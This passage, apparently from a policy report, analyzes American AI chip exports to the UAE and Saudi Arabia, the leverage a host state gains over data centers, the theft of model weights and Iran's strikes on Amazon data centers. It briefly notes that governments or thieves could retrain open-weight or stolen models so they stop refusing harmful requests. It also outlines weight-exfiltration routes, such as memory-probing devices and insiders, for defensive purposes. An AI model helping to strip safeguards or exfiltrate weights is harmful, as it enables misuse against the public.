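A government needs fewer chips each year to reach a given level of AI capability. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a CNAS report, cites research showing that the computing power needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 100,000 chips to train in May 2025 would take about 20,000 in December 2026. Tens of thousands of chips have therefore become more useful to a police force or an army, though less of a threat to the American lead in AI.

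Surveillance needs relatively few chips. Suppose each of the UAE's 11 million residents spends half an hour a day on the phone, and one GPU can transcribe 100 hours of speech in an hour. Transcribing every call would take about 2,300 GPUs, or 7 percent of G42's 2025 allowance. The government would also need access to the calls. But once a security service has recordings, the chips let it process far more of them than human listeners could. Intelligence analysts could use the same chips to search foreign-language messages or satellite images.

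For nuclear weapons modeling, the type of chip matters more than the number. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that simulates nuclear weapons, has about 44,000 AMD chips, so tens of thousands could be enough. But these simulations usually need 64-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit circuits from the GPU in its GB300 systems to make room for AI calculations. On paper, 35,000 of these GPUs have less than 2 percent of El Capitan's 64-bit speed, while the same number of AMD MI355Xs, the model already running in Saudi Arabia, would roughly match it. Software can imitate 64-bit arithmetic on other circuits, which narrows the gap for some programs.

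Computing power is also not the main obstacle to a first nuclear weapon. The United States built one in 1945 with almost no electronic computing, and neither Gulf state is known to have the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb requires. Better simulations would be more immediately useful for drones and missiles, because designers can test thousands of shapes on a computer before building one.

A government could use the chips for cyber operations by running many copies of a model to search for software flaws. If a rack of 72 GPUs could run 500 copies at once, G42's allowance would support more than 240,000. The results would depend heavily on the model. A developer that serves its own model from a Gulf data center can refuse such requests, but a government can download an open-weight model and train it to comply.

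With hundreds of thousands of chips, a state could train its own large models quickly enough to follow the leading developers. It would also need skilled researchers, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy note that many countries seeking chips lack them. The leading developers spend much of their computing power on experiments, so a state with only enough computing power for one large training run would have little chance to learn from its mistakes.

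### Emirati and Saudi uses so far

Both governments have spied on critics without large numbers of AI chips. Reuters reported in 2019 that former American intelligence officers had helped the UAE hack the phones of foreign officials, journalists and activists under a program called Project Raven. Three of the former officers agreed in 2021 to pay about $1.7 million to resolve American criminal charges. Also in 2019, the New York Times, citing American officials, reported that the Emirati government used ToTok, a messaging app with links to G42, to track users' conversations and movements. The app's makers denied it. In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a Saudi agent after he passed on information about the kingdom's critics.

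These operations, which relied on hacking tools, an app and an insider, are good evidence of whom the two governments wanted to watch, but not of how those governments have used chips approved since 2025. The UAE's state-owned defense group EDGE makes drones and guided weapons, and in November 2025 it announced a joint venture with the American company Anduril to produce autonomous aircraft. There is no public information on how much computing power EDGE uses or where.

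Model-building is much easier to trace because developers advertise their models. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models. G42 helped develop the Arabic model Jais that same year, and later K2 Think. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority began developing ALLaM, an Arabic model that Humain now uses in its chatbot. Most of these models serve ordinary purposes such as answering questions in Arabic, though a security service could adapt an open-weight one to read intercepted messages.

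American policy now permits some military use without a license. The July 2026 Federal Register rule includes the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces in its license exemption for Emirati government agencies. BIS expects its easier terms for military and dual-use goods to "better equip the UAE defense establishment to support U.S. interests". The exemption excludes government-owned corporations and contractors, so EDGE would still need a license. BIS also kept its general restrictions on dangerous uses and users.

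The rule loosened a restriction that directly affects weapons design. While the UAE was in group D:4, exporters needed a license for goods they knew were for certain Emirati rockets or drones, including those with a range of at least 300 kilometers. That requirement ended when the UAE left the group. An Emirati air force laboratory could now apparently buy American chips without a license to simulate a long-range drone, as long as the work had nothing to do with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

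Whether this serves American interests depends on whom the drones are used against. Better Emirati drones would have helped the United States in the war with Iran. They could harm American interests in Sudan, where Washington has objected to Emirati support for the RSF. Supplying the chips used to design a drone gives the exporter no say over who flies it.

### Renting instead of owning

Refusing to sell chips to a Gulf government would not stop it from renting them elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy conclude that limiting a country to fewer than tens of thousands of chips is unlikely to work, because large clusters are widely available for rent. The November 2026 rule on remote access restricts data centers that serve Chinese companies but not those that serve Emirati or Saudi ones.

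Rented chips were enough for the Technology Innovation Institute to train a notable model in 2023, Falcon 180B. It used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. G42's 2025 allowance alone amounts to almost 70 times as much computing power.

Renting works less well for secret or controversial projects. In 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated and ended the unit's access to some of its services that September. The unit had run a very large surveillance program without owning the chips, but a foreign company could stop the work once it became public, which would not have been possible if the unit had used its own data center.

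Ownership therefore benefits the state mainly by letting it act secretly and without anyone's permission. Armed forces also have another reason to want their own machines. *The Compute Coalition*, a second Carnegie paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), warns that a foreign provider might limit a military's access during a crisis, when it needs the computing power most. The UAE's exemption for its defense ministry meets this need, but a data center in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft owns and runs mostly would not.

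### The campus as a share of the world's computing power

The leverage that a host state gains depends partly on how much of the world's computing power it holds. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi can be converted into current chips under the following assumptions:

- The campus is finished and full, and the 5 GW includes power for cooling and other equipment.
- It contains only GB300 systems, at the same 3 kilowatts or so per GPU as Humain's project.
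- Each GPU counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents.
- The world had 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google about 5 million, or roughly a quarter of the total.
- The total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, the latest annual rate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and reached 52 million.
- The United States has 72 percent of this and China 10 percent. These are Epoch AI's shares of all AI computing power since 2022.
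- Every chip sold is installed and still works.

The campus's 1.6 million or so GPUs would then equal 4 million H100-equivalents.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | Campus as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 52 million | 8% |
| The United States | 37 million | 11% |
| China | 5.2 million | 77% |
| The largest single site | 1.7 million | 235% |

The number of chips per megawatt is one of the least certain assumptions. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that a GB300 server with 72 GPUs draws about 140 kilowatts. If the whole 5 GW went to such servers, the campus would hold 2.6 million GPUs and equal 12 percent of the world total. That estimate is too high if the 5 GW also has to cover cooling. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects a million H100-equivalents for a 1.2 GW site in Abilene,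 Texas. At that rate, 5 GW would power 4.2 million H100-equivalents, which supports the lower figure.

The comparison with China is also uncertain. China's own factories will add only about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so its share has probably fallen below 10 percent. If so, a full campus today would hold nearly as much computing power as all of China, or perhaps more.

The UAE's 5 GW campus does not exist yet, and the rest of the world will keep building data centers while the UAE builds it. Measuring the campus's share by electricity avoids having to adjust for newer chips. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW, so the campus would have equaled about a sixth of that. By 2030, AI data centers will probably use more than 100 GW, and the campus would account for at most 5 percent.

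American companies are to operate about 80 percent of the computing capacity going to the UAE, so the country would also have less control over some parts of the campus than others. On the estimate above, the remaining fifth would be 320,000 GPUs, with about half the computing power of the world's largest current site. That is plenty for any military or surveillance purpose, but only 1.5 percent of the world total.

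Ownership may not follow the same split. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips in the campus's first gigawatt, though OpenAI will use them. An Emirati company may therefore own a cluster that most discussions count as American.

### How construction changes the bargain

A hold-up is a demand for better terms after the other side has made an investment it cannot recover elsewhere. The economist Raymond Vernon described this pattern in oil and mining in 1971 and called it the obsolescing bargain. A government offers generous terms to attract a foreign company, then asks for more once the company has dug a mine it cannot move.

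Before construction begins in the Gulf, the exporter has the stronger position. Washington can refuse to license the chips, and an American company can build in Texas instead. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought in May 2025 that American leverage was probably greater then than it would be for years to come. They suggested that Washington could use it to demand an end to joint military exercises with China and the cancellation of any suspected Chinese military facilities in the UAE.

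After construction, the host controls the land, the power supply, the permits for expansion and the entry of staff, which can increase its leverage. In the model behind the second Carnegie paper, a 100 MW American data center is worth about $10 billion over its life, and before the war the UAE offered an advantage of 3.5 percent. For a one-gigawatt data center, that advantage would be worth roughly $3.5 billion. If the UAE had asked an American company for more than that before construction, the company would have done better to build at home.

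If the company built in Abu Dhabi anyway and later wanted to leave with its chips, it would have to pay again for buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. These make up about 20 percent of a data center's cost, or roughly $7.6 billion of the $37.9 billion that Epoch estimates for the campus's first gigawatt. A new American site would take about two years, and each year of delay costs $5.5 billion per gigawatt in the Carnegie model. Leaving would cost almost $19 billion in total, so the host could demand about five times as much as it could before construction. The true cost would probably be higher, since the chips would lose value during the delay.

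The UAE has used its control of a site in this way before. In 2010, after a dispute over landing rights for Emirati airlines in Canadian cities, it made Canada leave Camp Mirage, a base near Dubai that supplied Canadian troops in Afghanistan. Estimates of the cost of moving ran as high as 300 million Canadian dollars. In 2009, Kyrgyzstan announced that it would close an American air base, then agreed to keep it open for $60 million a year, more than three times the previous rent.

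With a data center, unlike a base, the host may have invested much of the money itself. G42 is building the Abu Dhabi campus and probably owns the first chips, and the UAE is paying for power stations to supply them. These assets would earn little without American chips and customers. China could not fill the buildings with comparable hardware in 2026, so the UAE has no good alternative to American tenants. Washington could therefore extract concessions from the UAE as easily as the UAE could from OpenAI. The UAE's position is stronger where an American company pays for its own data centers, as Microsoft plans to do with part of its $15.2 billion program.

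### Seizure, interruption and quiet bargaining

The most extreme way a host could use its control is to seize the data center, as governments in the Middle East seized foreign oil companies' assets in the twentieth century. Soldiers can occupy a building in an hour, and chips keep working under a new owner. But the new owner would need people who could run the cluster. Combining several companies' data centers for one project would be harder still, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expect that it "would not be straightforward". The government would also lose access to new chips and risk losing its assets in the United States and American military protection. Seizure makes sense only for a government that expects to lose these things anyway, for example after a revolution.

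A host could instead interrupt the service by cutting the power or keeping engineers out. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare countries that host AI data centers with OPEC and argue that even a single-digit share of the world's computing power could give a country real influence if it could credibly threaten to take that share offline. The comparison has a historical basis, since Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia both joined the 1973 oil embargo against the United States.

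Computing power gives a host state less leverage than oil, though, because unused computing time cannot be sold later and the chips age in the meantime. The Gulf states could keep their oil in the ground during the 1973 embargo and sell it afterward for several times the earlier price. In the Carnegie model, a new 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month, so shutting down a gigawatt would cost about $2 billion a month. Where G42 owned the chips, much of that loss would fall on the UAE.

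The damage to companies using the chips would depend on what they ran there. A developer that lost a training cluster could resume training from a saved copy elsewhere, perhaps weeks later, if it had the chips. A company that answered millions of users' questions from Abu Dhabi would need other capacity within minutes. If chips were scarce everywhere, it might not find any, and losing 8 percent of the world's supply would then do harm far out of proportion to the size of the loss.

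Quiet bargaining is much more likely than seizure or interruption, because the host can gain from it without losing the business. Suppose an American cloud company needs a permit for its next 200 MW of data center capacity. An official says approval would be easier if the company took a local partner or trained more Emirati engineers, and might also mention that the government hopes for looser export rules. The company could agree to the requests and lobby Washington for looser rules without anyone having made a threat. Gulf investments in American AI companies could add to the pressure.

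Some of the host state's leverage comes from ordinary government powers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that any country with data centers on its soil can tax their operators, make them work with local partners and require some data to stay in the country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that local law may compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The paper warns that host states could gain "structural leverage" over American decisions and use it in diplomatic disputes, and that high relocation costs would make this leverage difficult to undo.

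The Brookings paper sets out questions for later research and gives no example of a state using data centers in this way. The large AI sites in the Gulf are too new to offer one. The military bases are the closest precedents, and both hosts made limited demands about money or trade, not about the other country's basic foreign policy.

### Who depends on whom as the chips age

The exporter's strongest leverage over the host is its control of new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that an AI chip is useful for three to five years, and they call the threat to stop future licenses Washington's best tool for enforcing an agreement.

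A host that lost access to new chips would fall behind quickly even if its old ones never failed. If it had 8 percent of the world's computing power and the world total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, its share would fall to 3 percent after one year, 1.2 percent after two and less than half a percent after three. The hardware would soon be of little use for training leading models or putting pressure on the world market. It would still transcribe phone calls as well as when it was new, so a cut-off is a much weaker response to domestic surveillance.

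Losing access to repairs would take longer to affect the host. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If each fault had permanently disabled a chip, the cluster would have lost about 9 percent of its chips in a year and a quarter in three years. Many faults need only a restart, so the real loss would be smaller. A host could also take parts from some servers to keep others running. Without software updates, newly discovered security flaws would go unpatched, and after a few years the newest models might not run well on the chips.

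The balance therefore shifts over the life of the hardware:

| Stage | What the host can withhold | What the exporter can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Before construction | A site that the company could find elsewhere | All of the chips |
| First year of operation | A working site that would take about two years to replace | Repairs and updates, which matter little at first |
| After three to five years | The building and its power supply | The next generation of chips |

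The host has the most leverage over the exporter just after a large delivery. The exporter regains much of its leverage when the chips need replacing, but not all of it, because the host still has a finished data center with electricity. If electricity remains scarce in the United States, an American company will want to put its next chips in that data center too. Staged deliveries favor the exporter because the host is always waiting for the next one.

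The license exemption for G42 and Core42 weakens this advantage, but the two companies will have to apply to BIS to keep the exemption if they do not "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027. Becoming U.S. companies would presumably bring them more firmly under U.S. law, but the buildings would still be in the UAE, and the Emirati government would still decide who could enter them.

A cut-off would also hurt American companies in Abu Dhabi, so as their business there grew, Washington would more often prefer to give way on small matters. It would probably still act over a seizure or proof of secret Chinese access, because ignoring those would do it much more harm.

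### Building in democracies or in the Gulf

Spreading data centers among many countries can limit any one host's leverage. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins et al.) proposes that the United States build mainly with other democracies, in a loose network without a formal organization. Canada could offer hydroelectric power, northern Europe cool climates and wind, and Australia sunshine. The members would screen one another's investments faster and agree on common safety tests. The United States could also give them better access to chips.

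They warn against relying heavily on the Gulf, though they do not want to exclude it. They cite its ties to China, its governments' wish to use AI for surveillance and social control, and the danger of war. They also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause AI accidents, because officials hide failures and suppress criticism. That argument applies mainly to governments that develop their own leading models. An American company that trains a model in Abu Dhabi keeps most of its own safety procedures, though speaking openly about a failure might be harder there.

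The Gulf also lacks the electricity to host most of the world's AI. Its countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States and 1,900 in India. If AI data centers use 100 GW by 2030, they will need about 880 terawatt-hours a year, more than the Gulf generated in 2023. The Abu Dhabi campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, which the region can supply if it builds the power stations.

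The main weakness of the paper's proposal is that democracies build data centers slowly. By its own figures, a large data center takes an estimated 34 months in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany, compared with 22 in the UAE before the war. A one-year delay costs more than twice as much as a 50 percent rise in electricity prices, and companies will not accept that cost just to build in a democracy. The paper accepts this and focuses mostly on faster permits and grid connections. Democracies can build faster, since two American projects, in Texas and Indiana, started operating within about 18 months of the start of construction. But many local opponents of data centers object to the noise, water use and electricity prices, and faster permits may make them angrier.

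Supporters of Gulf sites begin their argument with the total computing power that the United States and its partners can build. The Middle East Institute (MEI) argues that the United States must expand this total through partnerships abroad, mainly in the Gulf, to outscale China. New Lines Institute (2026), another think tank, also favors cooperation with the UAE, with tiered security rules for the chips.

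MEI's argument holds only if Gulf sites add computing power, which they do when chips would otherwise sit idle for lack of electricity. A site in Finland, which the Carnegie model ranks third, would also add computing power in that case, so the electricity argument supports building abroad in general more than building in the Gulf.

Democratic hosts could use hold-ups too. Brookings notes that even close allies have their own laws on access to data, which may conflict with American interests. A Canadian government angry about tariffs might threaten to raise the price of electricity for American data centers. Allies are less likely to use the computing power against American interests, but the best protection against pressure from any of them is to have several hosts. A host with 2 percent of the world's computing power has little leverage unless it acts with others, as OPEC's members did.

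Egan supports data centers in the Gulf, but she wants the United States and its closest allies to keep the most advanced training, and she does not want the UAE and Saudi Arabia to overtake the United States in computing power. On current plans, they are not close to doing so. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, using newer chips than today's, will have the computing power of about 2 million H100s in early 2028. It expects a single OpenAI site in Shackelford County, Texas, to have the equivalent of 4.2 million by the end of that year.

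## Theft from and attack on data centers abroad

A data center abroad can be at risk even if the host government does not intend to misuse the chips or bargain over them. Thieves may copy the models that run there, and an enemy of the United States or the host may destroy the machines.

### Why thieves would want the weights

Training a leading model takes months and enormous amounts of computing power. A thief who copies the model's weights gets the finished model for almost nothing and can train it further so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A developer that discovers the theft cannot take the copy back. If China stole a model, it would still need chips to run it for many users, but it would have skipped the training that American chip controls aim to slow.

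A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers can encrypt the stored file, but chips have to compute with the decrypted weights, so every group of chips that runs the model holds a copy in memory. Each GPU in a GB300 system has 288 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the whole model. G42's 2025 allowance of 35,000 GPUs could therefore hold more than 4,000 copies.

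Confidential computing, which encrypts data in memory, reduces this exposure, but it works best against attacks over a network. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, connected to a server's memory, to extract the secret keys behind this kind of protection. An attacker has to open the server to connect the device, so the protection still depends on who can enter the building.

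### Who could reach the weights

The people who work in a data center have the most direct access to its hardware. An electrician does not need to understand AI to attach a small device to a server or carry out an old drive. Industry surveys cited in American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) suggest that insiders cause five times as many breaches at data centers as outsiders do.

The host's intelligence service has more ways to get into a data center. It can press an employee whose visa depends on the government, open equipment as it passes through customs, or tap the cables that leave the site. It may also be able to demand access under local law. The UAE's Project Raven hacked foreign officials' phones, but there is no public evidence that the country's intelligence services have stolen an AI model.

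A third state, such as China or Russia, could recruit the same employees. Its intelligence officers might find this easier in Dubai than in Texas, where the FBI would be looking for them. The third state could also hide spying devices in equipment it sells to the data center.

Some of these dangers are just as great in the United States. American technology companies regularly buy circuit boards, optical parts and cooling equipment from China, according to the American Security Project, and no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center. Hackers can attack a site in Ohio over the internet as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. US officials said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

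Putting a data center abroad mainly adds physical and legal risk. In the United States, the FBI can investigate a suspicious technician and a court can order a search. In the UAE, investigations and searches depend on a government that may itself be responsible for the theft.

The risk of theft also depends on the developer's other sites, because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Suppose a developer keeps the same weights at ten American sites, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a theft in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent (1 − 0.99^10). Adding a foreign site with a 5 percent chance raises it to about 14 percent. The developer could avoid this increase by keeping its best model off the foreign site.

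### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It defines five security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Attackers' resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
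| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | About ten experts, several months and up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading states' ordinary operations | About 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| 5 | Leading states' top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

RAND's scale rates attackers by their staff and budget, so it understates the danger from a host government. The Emirati intelligence services are much smaller than China's, but they would not need to spend much to get someone into a building in Abu Dhabi.

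Little is publicly known about which security level leading sites meet. In May 2025 Anthropic said its new safeguards should stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers from stealing its weights. It did not say the same of states that target the company specifically or of highly skilled insiders. The protection it described corresponds roughly to level 3. RAND thought stopping the most capable states would take much more investment.

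The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centers for military and intelligence use, but according to American Security Project, nobody had produced the standards for them by June 2026. Companies rarely report physical intrusions because no law requires it, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that sites are secure.

Reaching level 5 would probably require help from a government, for example to vet employees and catch foreign spies. An American site could get that help from the FBI. At a site in Abu Dhabi, the developer would have to rely partly on the Emirati security services, which it might also need to keep out.

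### Sites that train models and sites that run them

A site that trains a leading model holds the model's weights and also the training program, the data and the results of failed experiments, which could help a rival build its own next model. A thief could also take a model months before its developer releases it.

A site that only runs finished models holds fewer research secrets, but it must stay connected to its users. The developer can limit theft over that connection by capping outgoing data, because answers are much smaller than model weights. Suppose a site sends text to 100,000 users at once at 200 bytes per second each, or 20 megabytes per second. With a cap at that rate, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 28 hours if the thief used the whole connection, and almost four months if the thief hid the weights in 1 percent of the traffic. The cap would not prevent someone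 from physically removing a drive that holds the weights.

Developers also have less reason to train models abroad than to run them there. Brookings points out that distance from users matters when a model answers them in real time but hardly matters in training. A Gulf bank therefore has good reason to want its chatbot hosted nearby, while a developer choosing where to train cares mostly about electricity and cost.

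Data centers for training models and for serving users use the same hardware, so a developer can start training models at a site it built to serve users. A promise to run only finished models in Abu Dhabi would therefore need continued checking.

Some of OpenAI's weights are probably in the UAE already. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that officials there use OpenAI's models to help check applications against government rules, starting with food imports. The service runs on GPUs in Emirati data centers, which must therefore hold the models' weights. It is unclear which models the service uses. A small model would be adequate for checking food permits and much less valuable to a thief than OpenAI's best.

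### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

In wartime, an enemy may want to destroy a data center rather than steal from it. The main evidence of this danger is Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which began on March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel started bombing Iran. The American Security Project calls them the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI.

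Amazon said at the time that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a nearby drone strike had damaged one in Bahrain (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Drones hit two sites in the UAE and damage one in Bahrain | Amazon's statement |
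| April | A second part of the Bahrain network fails, and Amazon's whole cloud there goes offline | Press report |
| July 21 | Cruise missiles hit an Amazon site in Bahrain | Iran's claim, with some support from satellite images |
| September 15 | Amazon announces the permanent loss of data in both countries | Amazon's statement |

Sources give different dates for the first attack in Bahrain. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, dates it to April 30. Amazon had reported damage there in early March, so the later date may refer to the second failure, in April. Amazon's statement is more reliable on the March attack because the company described the damage within days.

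The July strike is less certain. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of its armed forces, said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Amazon declined to comment. Egypt Independent reports that satellite images showed extensive damage, but does not say how much was new. An attack probably took place, but only Iran has said that the site was destroyed. A strike in July cannot have interrupted much service, because Amazon's cloud in Bahrain had been offline since April.

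### What Amazon's customers lost

Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, and the zones in a region are up to about 100 kilometers apart. The UAE region has three zones.

On September 15, Amazon said it could not recover anything stored only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) describes the same announcement as the loss of several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. The UAE figure is consistent with Amazon's March account of two direct hits there, because Amazon had given up on only one zone.

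Amazon said in a statement that most customers had already moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Customers with no copy elsewhere lost their data. Amazon has not said who they were, but they may have included organizations that local rules prevented from storing data abroad.

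The Bahrain data was lost despite the several zones there, because the damage spread across more than one. According to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026), the damage exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand. Having several zones protects well against accidents, which rarely destroy two at once, but less well against an enemy that can hit one zone and then aim at the next. If fires independently destroyed each of two zones in 1 percent of years, they would destroy both in the same year only once in 10,000 years on average.

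As of mid-September, Amazon was replacing damaged equipment in the UAE and had promised an update on restoring service there "in the coming months" and one on Bahrain in early 2027. Before the announcement, the Wall Street Journal had reported that both damaged sites were still mostly offline and that Amazon had given no date for completing repairs.

If the same attack hit an AI data center, the developer would lose the use of the chips but not the model, because it can keep copies of its weights in other countries. Amazon's sites, which opened in 2019 and 2022, served all kinds of cloud customers, and the reports do not describe large losses of AI chips. Replacing a destroyed AI cluster would be much more expensive. At about $40,000 a chip, the GPUs in a 200 MW data center would cost around $2.6 billion, and the owner might have to wait for Nvidia to supply them.

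### Did military use make the sites targets?

The Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. Iranian media said in March that the aim was to find out whether the United States had military and intelligence work on the sites, according to the American Security Project. In July the Guards called the Bahrain attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik International. That month they also repeated the claim that Amazon supports the US military.

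Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contract does not show that the buildings in Bahrain or the UAE held any military data, and neither Iran nor Amazon has published evidence either way. Outsiders cannot tell by looking, since one building can serve both military and civilian customers. Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley professor quoted by Egypt Independent, said data centers carry no label showing that they hold military data.

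The laws of war allow an army to attack an object only if the object contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A server running American targeting software would probably qualify. Neither revenge for a strike on a power plant nor a wish to find out what a building contains would justify an attack.

Military use does not fully explain Iran's choice of targets. Early in the war, the Guards published a list of 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to hit, including some belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, which was still under construction and could not yet have been doing work for the US military. American ownership and economic importance were apparently enough to make a site a target. Keeping military work out of a data center would weaken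 an enemy's legal argument for attacking it, but might not prevent an attack.

The campus may also be used for military work. American rules now let the UAE's defense ministry receive advanced chips without a license, and Emirati officials are considering special protection for data centers that hold military data. If Emirati forces used the campus to plan strikes on Iran, Iran would have a much better argument for bombing it.

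### Attacks on data centers in other countries

Supporters of Gulf data centers can reply that no country is completely safe. In the United States, protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside data centers, according to American Security Project. The United States struck a data center in Iran during the war. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have virtually destroyed a data center used by the Russian military.

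These examples show that the risk exists everywhere, but its size varies by location. An explosive thrown over a fence may stop a generator for a few days, a smaller threat than the thousands of missiles and drones Iran fired at the UAE. Abu Dhabi is about 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast, so a slow drone can get there in an hour and a half, but Iran has no comparable way to hit a data center in Texas.

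Data centers in U.S. treaty allies would also be at risk if war broke out there. OpenAI has active or planned Stargate projects in Norway, which borders Russia, and in Japan, which is within range of Chinese and North Korean missiles.

A host's loyalty to the United States therefore does little to protect data centers from attack. Bahrain hosts the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet and has been closer to Washington than to Beijing for decades, yet Amazon lost more there than in the UAE. The UAE's data centers would still be within Iran's range even if the country had no Chinese partners, had never given weapons to anyone in Sudan and protected every model perfectly.

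If American-linked data centers become regular targets, governments may also turn to Chinese companies, the American Security Project warns. China cannot supply enough chips for a large Gulf campus, but it can offer cloud services, and Iran would have less reason to attack a Huawei data center.

No legal framework sets out the US government's duty to protect privately owned American AI infrastructure abroad, or who pays for an interruption in wartime. If American companies came to depend on the Gulf for much of their computing power, they would press Washington to defend it. Brookings compares this dependence to the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan and warns that it could lead to new American security commitments.

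### OpenAI's unsigned lease

Emirati and American officials had presented OpenAI as the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus. It was expected to take 1 GW of the planned 5 GW. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* describes the plans as stalled and cites a mid-September 2026 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had still not signed a lease.

OpenAI was willing to make such commitments elsewhere. In August it signed a 20-year lease for a 10 GW campus in Ohio, ten times its expected share in Abu Dhabi (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). This contrast is consistent with the war having made OpenAI hesitate, but OpenAI may instead have wanted a lower price or seen no reason to hurry while the buildings were unfinished. In September it told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE.

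OpenAI signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on November 2. Stanciuc reports that they cover government, investment and energy. Under a five-year agreement with a G42 subsidiary, OpenAI's models will go to Emirati government offices, businesses and schools. These deals bring OpenAI customers in the UAE, but selling models there is a much smaller commitment than leasing a gigawatt of data centers, since OpenAI could move its software to another building if a missile hit the first one.

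Construction has continued without a publicly confirmed lease. Telecompaper reports that G42's data center company is preparing for the next phase of the campus now that the first two buildings are finished. If OpenAI never signs, G42 will need other approved tenants and will have to pay for empty buildings until it finds some.

### Insurance

Property insurance usually excludes war, so owners need separate cover. Since the attacks, that cover has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not offer it. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told CNN that some clients were "thinking twice about whether they move forward".

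The model discussed by Just Security added a yearly insurance premium of 0.5 percent of the capital invested in a UAE data center, which may be too low. If a war destroyed half a site's value, that premium would cover the losses only if such a war came no more than once a century, before counting the insurer's costs and profit. If one came every 20 years, the premium would have to be at least 2.5 percent, or $75 million a year on a $3 billion data center.

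Governments could take over some of the risk. The UAE could promise to compensate tenants for war damage, which would cost it nothing in peacetime and might persuade OpenAI to sign. But a tenant would still lose months of computing time, and it could not buy new chips if Nvidia had none to spare.

### Burying, scattering and defending data centers

Even if the UAE splits the campus into smaller sites, the first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The options include putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. Officials are also considering interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. G42 said only that work was proceeding as planned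 and that it kept the details under continuous review.

The first gigawatt needs the protection most. Iran's April video included a map of its supposed location, and two of Reuters's sources confirmed that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The base's air defenses may help protect the campus, but a missile that misses the base could hit the campus, as could debris from intercepted missiles.

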